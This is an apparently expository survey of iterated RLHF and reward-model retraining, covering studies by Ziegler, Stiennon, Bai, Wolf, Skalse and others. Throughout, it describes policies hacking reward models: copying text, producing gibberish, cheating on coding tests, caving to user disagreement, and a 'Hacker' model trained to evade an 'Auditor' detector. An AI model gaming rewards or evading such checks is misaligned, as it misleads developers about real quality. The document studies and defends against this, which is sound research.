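*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* had both the first and the most intensive retraining schedule. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model with 774 million parameters on four tasks. Two involved continuing a passage from a book, one in a cheerful style and the other in a vividly descriptive style. The other two involved summarizing Reddit posts and news articles. For each prompt, paid labelers picked the best of four outputs.

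The team set a number of labels that had to arrive before training could pass episode n:

labels(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀)(1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²)

Here N₀ is the number of labels collected before training and N is the final total. The formula schedules three quarters of the additional labels for the first half of the run. The team spaced the 19 retrainings evenly by label count, so about half of them fell in the first 30% of the run. Each time, they discarded the old reward model and trained a new one from the original language model on all the labels collected so far.

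As a control, they trained other policies on a fixed reward model that had learned only from the original model's outputs. This made no difference on the style tasks. With 5,000 labels, people split 50–50 between the two policies' cheerful passages and 48–52 on the descriptive ones. These tasks were easy to learn, since 20,000 labels did no better than 5,000. The team also held the policies to a KL divergence of 6 to 10 nats, so their outputs probably stayed close to the ones that people had already labeled.

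On summaries, people preferred the policy whose reward model was retrained. The paper's introduction gives its win rate on Reddit posts as 71%, but the detailed results give 64%, and 65% on news articles. Each comparison covered 1,024 texts, so sampling error is only about 1.5 percentage points. Variation between training runs is a bigger worry, because runs with human labels were too expensive to repeat. On Reddit posts, the retrained policy with 60,000 labels beat the one with 30,000 only 40% of the time. Chance differences between runs could explain that result, and they could also explain some of the advantage of retraining.

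A more basic problem was that the retrained policies were what Ziegler and colleagues call "smart copiers". They copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news, but they liked the first three sentences of the source even better.

Copying does keep a summary accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each model on each of two datasets, 26 and 29 of the copying models' summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries. But they also suspected that some labelers looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. If so, more labels from the same people would only have reinforced the copying.

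Continuous collection made such habits hard to catch. By the time the labeling company identified a poor worker, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. The company also mixed in test questions with agreed answers, but these used outputs from the original model, so labelers could in principle tell them from the real questions as the policy changed. The researchers agreed with one another on the best of four outputs about 60% of the time, but with the labelers only about 40% of the time. Guessing would give 25%.

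Ziegler and colleagues concluded that labels should be collected in batches, with the reward model frozen while the policy trains. Separating the steps would also make bugs easier to find, because in the continuous system a fault in any part broke the whole run.

### Retraining between runs

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected human comparisons in batches for the Reddit task and trained four generations of reward model, using models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. The first generation learned from about 10,800 comparisons, and the dataset grew to about 65,000. They trained each generation on all the comparisons collected so far, then kept it fixed while training a policy against it. Each policy started from a model trained on human-written summaries rather than from the previous policy.

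People preferred the smaller policy's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that was trained only to imitate human summaries.

This success with a fixed reward model seemed to conflict with the Atari experiments, where labels gathered only at the start led to bizarre play. One possible explanation is that Stiennon and colleagues used a KL penalty to restrain the policy, while the Atari experiments had none. But Ziegler and colleagues also used a KL penalty, so it can't explain why the new summaries were better than theirs.

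Stiennon and colleagues emphasize label quality. They trained their labelers, answered questions in a shared chat room and gave regular feedback. On a sample of pairs, the labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves. Their largest model was also nearly nine times the size of the earlier model, and larger models may need fewer labels to learn a preference.

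The starting point probably mattered too. When Ziegler and colleagues started from a model trained on human summaries, the resulting policy copied whole sentences from Reddit posts only 6% of the time, against 71% without that first stage. Neither team ran experiments to separate these explanations.

The conflict with the Atari results is also smaller than it looks, because Stiennon and colleagues froze their reward model only within a run. Over the whole project, they kept collecting comparisons on newer policies' outputs and updating the model.

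Even so, when the team trained policies against the third-generation reward model with weaker and weaker KL penalties, people's ratings rose and then fell. Eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to people's preferences. The team tested only one generation, so the result doesn't show whether retraining made the next reward model harder to exploit.

Later rounds also need harder judgments. An appendix to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that labelers' agreement with the researchers ranged from about 85%, for the best labelers comparing a model's summary with a human one, to about 65%, for the weakest labelers comparing two summaries from the same trained policy. The researchers agreed with each other only about 65% of the time on those same-policy pairs. A majority vote of three labelers raised agreement from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected one label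 per pair to cover more pairs.

Mixing old and new labels assumes that people's standards stay the same. To check this, the team included comparisons between the imitation-trained model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches. The share of labelers who preferred each stayed about constant, which suggests the old labels were still valid.

### Comparisons between good answers

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained reward models on people's conversations with a chat assistant. On helpfulness, the gap between two answers' scores accurately predicted how often people would prefer the higher-scoring one. But when both answers scored highly, the reward model picked the better one less often. Very good answers were rare in the data and are harder to tell apart. This is a reason to retrain,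 because reinforcement learning moves the policy toward these high scores, where the reward model is least reliable.

The team measured the effect by splitting their comparisons in half and fitting a reward model to each half. They trained a policy against one model and scored its answers with the other. The two scores agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave higher scores. This test understates the problem if both reward models make the same mistakes.

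Iterated RLHF was meant to supply the missing data. A policy trained for high scores should produce answers near the top of the scale, so the next reward model could learn to rank such answers from comparisons of them. The team updated its models roughly weekly for about five weeks and collected 22,000 new comparisons.

Reinforcement learning can make a policy's answers less varied, which would make the new comparisons repetitive. Bai and colleagues therefore gave the crowd-workers several policy snapshots at once, taken from different stages of training and different rounds.

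Using several models also lets workers compare an old policy's answer directly with a new one's. A reward model learns only from differences within pairs. In the toy example with answers A, B and C, suppose the early labels compare A with B and the later ones compare slightly different versions of C with each other. Then no label compares C with A, and the reward model's ranking of the two depends on how it generalizes.

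Crowd-workers clearly preferred the retrained models, but those models had more data and better training settings than the earlier ones. Bai and colleagues therefore compared two 52-billion-parameter policies that differed only in their reward models' training data. One reward model was trained on about 44,000 comparisons from the initial assistant. The other was trained on the same total number, with about 15,000 from each of three sources: the initial assistant, a version that gave the highest-scoring of several sampled answers, and the policies from the weekly updates. Crowd-workers clearly preferred the policy whose reward model was trained on the mixture.

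This is the best early evidence that newer data helps beyond adding more of it. But only a third of the mixture came from the weekly updates, so the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the best-of-several answers. The crowd-workers also changed over the project, and Bai and colleagues think their quality probably improved, so the newer comparisons may have been better labeled as well as more relevant.

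Retraining didn't make the scores fully reliable. Policies improved during training, but crowd-workers' ratings still didn't match the reward models' predictions. The final reward model's accuracy was 74% on comparisons from the initial assistant, 70% on the best-of-several answers and 67% on the newest policies. This decline would be expected if better answers are harder to rank, and it means each round of labels trains the reward model slightly less reliably than the one before.

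Collecting more comparisons doesn't help if workers are asked the wrong question. Anthropic's earlier policies answered almost any sensitive message in the same exaggerated way, for example by recommending therapy to users who expressed mild displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained the policies too hard on harmlessness. To produce the harmlessness data, workers had tried to provoke the assistant and had chosen the more harmful of two answers. The labels therefore showed what to avoid but contained little information about how to answer a harmful request well. Bai and colleagues eased the problem by training on more helpfulness prompts, and planned to ask workers for the best answer in future.

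### New answers scored by an old judge

Most research groups can't afford weekly human comparisons, so many pipelines collect new answers from the policy but label them with a fixed model. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) published one such recipe in *RLHF Workflow*. They trained a reward model on public preference datasets, then ran three rounds with an 8-billion-parameter policy. In each round, the policy wrote many answers to each of 20,000 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst. They then used DPO, which trains directly on preferences, to update the policy on all the pairs collected so far.

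On AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark of chat quality that corrects for length, the policy won 31.3% of comparisons. DPO without the extra rounds won 22.5%, and the starting model won 10.2%. The new answers clearly helped, even without new judgments.

The policy also learned the fixed reward model's errors. Dong and colleagues found that their reward model mildly favored longer answers, and the policy's answers became much longer than the starting model's. Retraining on new human labels might have corrected this, but the researchers had to notice it themselves and subtract a length penalty from the reward. They also report that they could reach 44.8% on AlpacaEval 2, but only with a significant drop on academic tests. They presented a lower-scoring model after checking its answers by hand, so their own judgments in effect served as a small additional source of labels.

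A related approach retrains the reward model on synthetic labels for the policy's latest answers. Ackermann and colleagues compared it with their own method of reweighting the old human comparisons. Their method won more often in both summarization and chat. They had to reimplement the synthetic-label method from its published description, so a better implementation might do better. Still, synthetic labels on fresh answers don't seem to be automatically better than human labels on old ones.

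### Four simulated rounds

None of these projects measured how exploitation changes from one round to the next. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) measured this change in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* by replacing the human judges with a gold reward model, as Gao and colleagues had done for a single round.

Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 410 million, and the retrained reward models 70 or 160 million. Each round went as follows:

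1. The latest policy writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The gold model marks the better answer in each pair.
3. A new reward model, always starting from the same base network, learns from the labeled pairs.
4. The policy trains against that reward model for 6,000 steps, with a small KL penalty.

The researchers ran four rounds and repeated most configurations eight times with different random seeds. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy on 2,000 instructions it had not trained on.

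Retraining reduced the policy's exploitation of the reward model. In the best configuration, the gap between the proxy reward and the gold reward shrank from round to round, and the policy earned more gold reward at a given KL divergence. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. In the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL whenever the policy had restarted from the original model.

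But the gains shrank, and for most configurations they had largely stopped after three rounds. Every design still showed some overoptimization after the fourth round. Gao and colleagues' rough formula also implies that each extra round adds less than the one before.

Average scores don't show all of the remaining problem, because training depends most on the answers with the highest scores. So Wolf and colleagues rescaled the proxy and gold scores to the same mean and spread and compared their whole distributions. The distributions were closest when the policy's answers resembled those in the reward model's training data, and they separated again as the policy moved away from that data. This happened in every round, but fastest in the first. Each retraining therefore seems to widen the range of answers that the reward model scores accurately, but a policy that trains for long enough can still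 move outside that range.

Repeated retraining could in theory reach a stable point, where the reward model judges the answers of the policy trained against it so well that another round would leave it unchanged. Wolf and colleagues cite a mathematical result that guarantees steady progress toward such a point, but it requires, among other conditions, that a small change in the reward model cause only a small change in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition, since a slight change in scores can make a completely different answer the best one.

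### Which comparisons to keep

After several rounds, developers have several sets of comparisons and must choose which ones to train the next reward model on. Wolf and colleagues tried using only the latest 1,000 comparisons, combining all the sets, and drawing a mixed sample of 1,000.

Keeping all the data worked best, especially when the policy had moved 50 to 200 nats. The mixed sample came next, slightly ahead of using only the latest data. Including each instruction exactly once in the sample helped only a little. The ranking was already visible in the second round.

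These results combine the effects of more data and fresher data. By the fourth round, the reward model that kept all its comparisons had 4,000, four times as many as in the first. Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from having more data of any kind, which also helped in Gao and colleagues' experiments. But the reward models that always had 1,000 comparisons also improved a lot over the first round, and the only change for them was which policies the answers came from. None of the three options uses 4,000 comparisons of the original policy's answers, so the study doesn't show how much fresh data adds when the amount of data is equal. Anthropic's controlled comparison suggests that it still adds something.

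Old comparisons are useful because a policy that restarts from the original model passes through its old behavior again, and a reward model trained only on the latest answers might guide it poorly there. McKinney and colleagues suspected this problem in their robot simulation. Keeping the old comparisons makes reward model training take longer every round, but the extra training costs little compared with the labels.

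Wolf and colleagues also tried to carry over information by combining the old reward models. They averaged the models' scores, took the lowest score that any of them gave, or averaged their network weights. With reward models of 70 million parameters, none of these methods did much better than using the newest model alone. With 160 million, averaging the scores and taking the lowest both did substantially better, and by the fourth round they came close to keeping all the data. Combining scores takes more computation, because every old reward model has to score every answer during training.

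### Where the policy restarts

The choice of starting policy mattered at least as much as the data. Restarting each round from the original model was most reliable. Continuing from the latest policy did worst, even though that policy had already learned a lot. The policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth. With the same rule for choosing data, policies that restarted from the original model improved in every round.

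By the third round, the evaluator had improved but the policy could not benefit from it. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's answers losing variety during long training. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the policy produces. Suppose a policy gives the exploit C 999 times in 1,000 and the good answer A once. An accurate reward model would now score A higher than C, but the policy produces A so rarely that training seldom rewards it.

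The new comparisons have the same problem. If both answers in each pair come from that policy, only about 2 of 1,000 pairs will contain an A and a C. Almost all the others will compare one version of the exploit with another. From such a pair, the reward model can learn which version is less bad, but that is little help in finding a good answer.

Wolf and colleagues also tried a compromise that starts the next round partway between the last round's starting point and its final policy:

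new start = (1 − η) × old start + η × final policy

The calculation applies to the networks' weights, and η sets how much of the last round's training to keep. With η = 0 the policy restarts from the same point every round, and with η = 1 it continues from where the last round ended. The compromise improved steadily on average, but it did not match full restarts within four rounds or recover the runs that had overoptimized badly. It did better with the larger reward model, and the researchers expect that it could match full restarts given more rounds.

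In RLHF Workflow, by contrast, Dong and colleagues continued from the latest policy in each of three rounds and halved the training time with no loss of performance. Several differences may explain this. Their method kept measuring the policy's distance from the original model, while Wolf and colleagues' compromise measured it from the start of the current round, so small changes could add up across rounds. Dong and colleagues also trained on recorded pairs, which can teach a policy about an answer that it no longer gives. And their policies may never have become as overoptimized as those that Wolf and colleagues could not recover. Continuing from the latest policy is probably safe if the developer stops each round early enough.

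Restarting repeats computation, and it also limits how far the policy can improve, because every round has to relearn the useful behavior from scratch. When Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of retraining, they assumed that each round continues where the last one stopped, but that approach failed in these experiments. Adam Gleave's proposal to roll the policy back to its last checkpoint is a compromise between restarting and continuing.

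The simulation is favorable to retraining in some ways. The gold model defines the standard, so its labels are always correct and consistent. Human labelers tire and change their minds, and they agree less as the answers get better. The policy was also tiny by current standards. On the other hand, Wolf and colleagues used only 1,000 comparisons per round and trained the policy very far from its starting point. The final policies of Stiennon and colleagues moved only 14 to 18 nats, but the distances aren't directly comparable because their summaries had at most 48 tokens (words or parts of words), while the answers in the simulation had up to 256. A developer who collects more labels and trains more gently could see less exploitation in every round.

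### Updating the reward model at every step

Between rounds of retraining, the policy trains against a reward model that is going out of date. Retraining the full reward model after every policy update would be too expensive. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes R2M, which updates a small part of the reward model at every step and uses no new human labels.

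R2M gives the reward model a new component that takes as input the policy's hidden states, the numbers the policy network computes internally as it processes an answer. Huang and colleagues had found that these states carry information about quality. An answer people liked and one they disliked produced less similar states than two answers with the same label, and the difference grew in deeper layers. Training updates only the new component and the final scoring layer, while the language model at the core of the reward model stays frozen.

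At each step, the policy generates several answers to each prompt and trains on their scores. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers then become a new pair, and the reward model learns to prefer the one it just scored higher. An extra loss term spreads the scores for each prompt further apart, because late in training the answers become so similar that they score about the same.

The table compares R2M with several variants, all using the same learning algorithm. The chat results are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for an 8-billion-parameter model, and the summarization results are win rates on Reddit posts for a 2.8-billion-parameter model.

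| Reward model | Chat (%) | Summaries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 22.9 | 42.3 |
| Frozen | 28.4 | 75.3 |
| Trained further on stored preferences, then frozen | 30.5 | 67.3 |
| Scoring layer updated on its own rankings | 31.0 | 66.9 |
| Hidden states added, no updates | 24.4 | 50.6 |
| R2M | 34.5 | 81.6 |

R2M did best on both tasks and added little to the running time or memory use. It also raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs from 72.3% to between 77.4% and 78.6%. Replacing the policy's hidden states with random noise removed the gain in chat, so those states seem to supply useful information.

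Updating the scoring layer on its own rankings is the closest test of retraining without new information. It helped a little in chat, but it produced considerably worse summaries than a frozen reward model did. This fits how the labels arise, since an exploit that already has the top score will always receive the favorable label. In the toy example, the frozen evaluator gives C a 9, so C is labeled the preferred answer in the new pair, and the update widens its lead over A.

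R2M uses the same kind of label, so its advantage must come mostly from the hidden states, not from correcting the reward model's mistakes. That may be enough when the mistakes are small and the states reveal them. Huang and colleagues argue that R2M resists overoptimization, citing policies that moved further from their starting point, earned higher reward and still did better on the benchmarks. The higher reward is weak evidence because the reward model was changing and one term in its loss deliberately spread the scores. The benchmark results are better evidence, but they are final scores and don't show where quality would have peaked with longer training.

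Cooper, the mathematics method, also updates its reward model continually. There is better reason to think it corrects exploits, because its labels depend on an automatic checker and not on the reward model's own ranking.

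## Does repairing known exploits stop new ones?

Repeated retraining neither protected KataGo from new ring attacks nor ended overoptimization in Wolf and colleagues' simulation. Both results cast doubt on the fourth premise of the argument for retraining, that exploits run out, or at least that retraining repairs them faster than the policy finds new ones.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, treat hacking as a disagreement about order. Let J(π) be the average total reward that a policy π earns. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

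J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′)

If no such pair exists, the two rewards are unhackable, and training that raises the proxy reward can never lower the true one. Ties don't count as disagreement, so an unhackable proxy may give the same reward to policies whose true rewards differ.

In their example, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and cleaning each room has a true value of 1. A proxy that assigns 1 to the attic, 1 to the bedroom and 0 to the kitchen is unhackable, even though it leaves out a third of the value. A proxy that assigns value only to the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic (true value 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (true value 2).

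Whether a proxy can safely ignore differences in value also depends on the values. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, rewarding each equally is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, equal rewards are unsafe, because the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, even though they are worth less (2.5 versus 3).

The safe proxies are safe only because the robot must either clean a room or skip it. Suppose it can also clean a room with some probability, and the proxy again gives reward only for the attic and bedroom.

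| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always cleans the attic, never the other rooms | 1 | 1 |
| Cleans the attic nine times in ten and always cleans the kitchen | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The proxy now scores the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general for any set of policies that has volume, meaning that it contains a region where every probability can shift slightly in any direction. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

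The proof treats a policy's value as a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation, where the weights are the rewards. Sums with different weights rise fastest in different directions, so some small change in behavior raises one and lowers the other. Considering only near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't avoid the problem, because those sets also have volume and so leave room for such a change.

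If the set of policies is finite, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking. But training adjusts a language model's word probabilities by small amounts, so an infinite set describes its possible policies better. The theorem may still not apply to a particular network, because the policies that network can represent could form a set with no volume. Skalse and colleagues give two examples of these sets, one with such a proxy and one without.

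A retrained reward model is still a proxy. Unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true standard does, hackable pairs will still exist however many times it is repaired. These are pairs of policies in which the one the model scores higher is worse by the true standard.

### Small errors and large ones

Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability arguably too strict, because it counts tiny disagreements and pairs of policies that training would never reach. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy reward gives no credit for solving climate change, but the robot is very unlikely to find a solution while learning to wash dishes. They stress that a hackable reward doesn't guarantee hacking, and that developers had usually avoided it by taking some care. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

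*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the result to errors in a world model, a simulator that predicts what each action will lead to. A policy trained in a faulty simulator can exploit its faults much as it would exploit a reward model's. The earlier proof doesn't carry over, because value is not a weighted sum of a simulator's predictions. The new proof compares, at each policy, the direction of change that raises true value fastest with the one that raises simulated value fastest. If they differ anywhere, a small step can raise one value and lower the other, and if they agree everywhere, the two values rank all policies identically.

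This argument works for any two ways of valuing policies, so the reward theorem is a special case. The paper also corrects the result on finite lists of policies, which fails when the policies' visit counts all lie on a single line. For simulators, even a finite list doesn't guarantee that a safe and informative approximation exists.

The paper then relaxes the definition so that a disagreement counts only if both sides prefer their favorite by more than ε. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1, and the simulator's probabilities are off by at most δ. No disagreement larger than ε can occur if the effective planning horizon, roughly the number of steps the policy looks ahead, is at most

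H = ((1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing δ to 0.0001 extends it to 101 steps, so planning about ten times further ahead requires a simulator a hundred times more accurate.

A similar tolerance makes sense for reward models. If the proxy's estimate of every policy's value is off by at most e, it can't score one policy more than e above another when the first is truly worse by more than e. Those two gaps would add up to more than 2e, and the errors on two policies can explain at most 2e. Retraining would therefore be good enough if it made the largest error small across every policy that training can reach. But labels directly reduce errors only on labeled behavior, and the toy evaluator's one large error was on the unlabeled answer C.

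### A guarantee for repaired rewards

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* gives a result that comes closer to a guarantee that repairs can work. Its method adds a correction learned from preferences to a flawed, hand-written reward. In the traffic simulation, the reward was the cars' average speed, and the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramp so that other cars could not merge and slow them down.

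Each round trains a policy on the current reward, then collects preferences between its behavior and that of a reference policy, such as one already in use. A neural network then relearns the correction from all the preferences so far. The training objective keeps the correction near zero where the original reward ranked a pair correctly. Where the original ranked a pair wrongly, it favors lowering the score of the worse behavior over raising the score of the better one. This suits exploits because their scores are too high.

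The theorem states that if two successive rounds of training produce the same policy, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy by the true standard. Roughly, this is because the current reward was fitted to comparisons between that policy and the reference. If the policy were worse, those comparisons would have shown it, the reward would rank the reference higher, and training would have produced a different policy.

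The proof needs several assumptions:

- Preferences contain no noise, and they reflect regret, meaning how much each action loses compared with the best action available.
- The comparisons cover every pair of behaviors that the two policies can produce.
- The corrected reward agrees with all of the preferences, and the policy is optimal for that reward.
- The policy has stopped changing.

The last assumption comes close to assuming that the exploits have run out. A policy that moves from one exploit to the next keeps changing, and the theorem doesn't show that the changes ever stop. The guarantee is also modest, because the reference policy may be poor. In one test environment, a small grid world about watering tomatoes, the researchers had trained the reference policy to water only some of them. The repaired reward is unhackable relative to a set of just two policies, so this doesn't conflict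 with the theorem of Skalse and colleagues.

The researchers also doubt that people would judge whole runs by regret. Their experiments used noisy simulated preferences based on total reward, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them. Even so, the repaired rewards produced policies better than the reference in all four environments, whereas the other learning methods often oscillated or got worse as more preferences were added. But when training continued for longer on the finished rewards, performance in the blood-glucose simulation eventually deteriorated, presumably because that reward still had errors that training of normal length never reached.

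A second guarantee applies to a version of the method that explores more deliberately. The policy's total shortfall over T rounds grows in proportion to √T, so its average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero. This assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of a known list of features. Every error is then a wrong weight on a listed feature, so enough well-chosen comparisons will correct them all and leave no exploits. Nobody has such a list for good essays or conversations. The experiments left out the extra exploration because its calculations are intractable for complex rewards.

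### Hunting for exploits in advance

Developers can try to find exploits before the policy does, as the KataGo researchers did with their adversaries. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) automated this for language models with Adv-RM.

Each round needs two reward models that differ, for example, in the order of their training data. An adversary, itself a language model, trains to write answers that one of them, the target, scores highly and the other scores very low. Its reward is the target's score minus eight to twelve times the other model's score, and it gets this only if the target scores the answer above the starting model's average.

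The attack worked on large public reward models. In a sample of 50 attacks per model, human judges agreed that the adversary's answer was worse than the alternative in 100% for a model with 27 billion parameters, 83% for one with 70 billion and 79% for one with 340 billion. The smallest model overrated answers that just repeated the question, the middle one overrated long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest overrated answers without punctuation. Attacks on one model mostly failed on the others, so each seems to have its own weaknesses.

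To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired each adversarial answer with an ordinary answer from the starting model and marked the ordinary one as preferred. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data and trained a new reward model from scratch. Nobody checked the pairs by hand, so the method assumes that an answer is bad if reward models strongly disagree about it. In a test with a gold reward model, this assumption held for the adversary's answers, where disagreement and quality had a correlation of −0.70. For ordinary answers, the correlation was only −0.05.

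After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. When the team trained policies on the repaired reward model, the policies kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary training. Their best quality rose only a little, so the main benefit was that quality declined later, which would still help a developer who can't tell exactly when to stop. The two rounds increased the computation from 224 to 672 GPU-hours.

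The attack's failure is weak evidence that no exploits remained, because the adversary looks only for answers on which two reward models disagree. If both make the same mistake, the method can't find it, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the trained policies worse, probably because the adversary's answers were too similar to one another and the reward model overfitted to them.

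### A separate detector

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reward model frozen and trains a separate detector. In the first stage, a language model called the Hacker learns to earn high scores from the reward model while evading a small network called the Auditor, which learns to detect its exploits. The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activity instead of its score. It also trains on stored older exploits that it had missed, so that it doesn't forget them. In the second stage, an ordinary policy trains on the reward model's score multiplied by a factor that falls toward zero when the Auditor detects a likely exploit.

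The researchers also used the Hacker's exploits to retrain the reward model in the usual way, then trained a policy on the result. This repair helped, but less than the Auditor did. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the share of answers in which the policy abandoned a correct answer because the user disagreed fell from 67.6% with ordinary training to 43.1% with the retrained reward model. The Auditor lowered it to 36.4%, close to the starting model's 34.1%. On coding problems, cheating fell from 56.9% to 32.3% with the retrained reward model and to 18.4% with the Auditor.

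Beigi and colleagues attribute the difference to retraining being a one-time fix that the policy can eventually get around, while the Auditor checks answers throughout training. But the Auditor is also frozen in the second stage, so continued learning can't be the reason it did better. A likelier reason is that it has more information. Among answers with high scores, the reward model gave genuine answers an average of 0.91 and exploits 0.89, while the Auditor gave them 0.89 and 0.21. The reward model's internal activity contained information missing from its score, and one round of retraining apparently recovered only part of it. Freezing the Auditor relies on the assumption that the Hacker searches for exploits harder than an ordinary policy will. The comparison also doesn't show what more than one round of retraining would achieve.

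### A counseling model retrained on its own exploits

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of the premise that exploits run out. It trained a language model to write a mental health counselor's next reply in a conversation, using a reward model trained on the judgments of clinical psychologists.

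The team measured real quality with MindEval, a benchmark in which one language model plays a patient for ten turns and another rates the conversation from 1 to 6. Over 200 training steps, the reward model's score kept rising, while the MindEval score rose and then fell. By the end, about 60% of replies to a held-out set of conversations began with "Okay", up from almost none. The policy also asked several questions at once, offered the patient menus of options and explained the science behind exercises nobody had asked about. A second policy, trained to write stories on a different reward model, put the word "galactic" into almost every story, whatever the prompt.

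These exploits are mild compared with gibberish or missing punctuation. Starting one reply with "Okay" does no harm, and a psychologist comparing two replies might well prefer the one that starts that way. It becomes a flaw when most replies do, which comparing single replies can't show. The team therefore also trained on conversations in which the policy wrote up to four replies, so that the repetition would appear in the reward model's input. MindEval scores still rose and then fell.

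Baldo and colleagues then tried to repair the counseling reward model. They had a list of 20 behaviors that a language model had identified as exploits during a training run, along with replies that showed them. They built about 15,000 new pairs from those replies. In each pair, the preferred reply showed none of the listed behaviors and scored in the top quarter on the old reward model, while the rejected reply to the same prompt showed at least one. They added these pairs to the original 30,000 or so and trained a new reward model.

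The repaired reward model's accuracy on the test set was 78.61%, against 78.48% before the repair. So the repair hadn't damaged its general judgment, but the test didn't show whether the new model was harder to exploit, because accuracy on ordinary pairs mostly measures what the toy evaluator was already good at, such as telling answer A from answer B.

When the team trained a policy on the new reward model, MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept climbing. The exploits were mostly different from the earlier ones. This suggests the new pairs taught the reward model to reject much of what they covered, and the policy then found other ways to score well.

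The test covers only one task and one round of repair, and its reward models and conversations are private. The new labels were also weak, because no psychologist judged the pairs and the preferred replies had to score well on the old reward model. Any unlisted flaw that the old model scored too highly could therefore enter the new data as good practice. Fresh comparisons by psychologists might have done better. The result counts against the idea that developers can fix a reward model by listing its known exploits and training them away, but it is weaker evidence against iterated RLHF with good human labels.

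### Penalties that change during training

Baldo and colleagues propose an alternative called Dynalize, which leaves the reward model frozen and adds a changing list of penalties. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent responses with their scores. It looks for flaws that the reward model seems to be rewarding, and describes any new one in a sentence or two. A smaller language model then checks every response against the current list. The policy's reward is

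reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × (number of penalties triggered)

A penalty leaves the list once none of the sampled responses trigger it. Each proposal can add at most one penalty, and a separate check discards duplicates. All of this runs in the background, so training doesn't wait for new penalties.

The list of 20 behaviors came from the first counseling run with this method. The table compares the method with training on the reward model alone. Story quality is the score on EQ-Bench, a creative writing benchmark, from 0 to 100.

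| Task | Reward | Best score during training | Score at step 200 | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling (MindEval) | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 0.32 |
| Counseling (MindEval) | With changing penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.12 |
| Stories (EQ-Bench) | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 4.1 |
| Stories (EQ-Bench) | With changing penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 1.6 |

The penalties raised the peak and made the later decline much smaller but didn't remove it. The language model that wrote the penalties also rated the conversations, which could favor the method. When Baldo and colleagues had two other models rate the same counseling conversations, the advantage late in training was about the same with one and larger with the other. Dynalize also did better than the reward model alone in the longer conversations and when both used the retrained reward model.

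The reward model is frozen here, but the full evaluator also includes the list of penalties, which keeps changing in response to the policy's latest behavior. Dynalize is in this sense a lightweight form of retraining that uses a written rule in place of thousands of new pairs. The drawback is that it relies on a language model to judge what counts as a flaw. The team told the language model to be conservative and to report nothing rather than penalize genuine quality.

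The timing of the penalties gives a rough picture of whether new exploits were becoming rarer. In counseling, 11 penalties were added in the first 100 steps and 9 in the second 100, the last at step 187. In story writing, 11 were added in the first half and 4 in the second. So new exploits became less frequent in story writing, but barely so in counseling. These counts are imperfect, since the language model might detect an old habit late.

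Many of the counseling penalties are also similar to one another. Those added at steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177 all concern explanations the patient didn't ask for, such as why an exercise works or how sleep affects mood. Either the policy kept finding new versions of the same exploit, as KataGo's attackers did with rings, or the check for duplicates let through several descriptions of one behavior. In the first case, repairs that cover only the exact examples would never catch up, so success would depend on how broadly each correction generalizes.

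### Repair comes after the exploit

Dynalize can penalize a behavior only after it appears in the policy's responses, which the researchers list as a limitation. The habit of starting responses with "Okay" spread just as fast with Dynalize as without it until the list included a penalty that covered it. Retraining has the same delay, as the Atari runs showed, and how much the delay matters depends on how much harm the exploits do before they are repaired.

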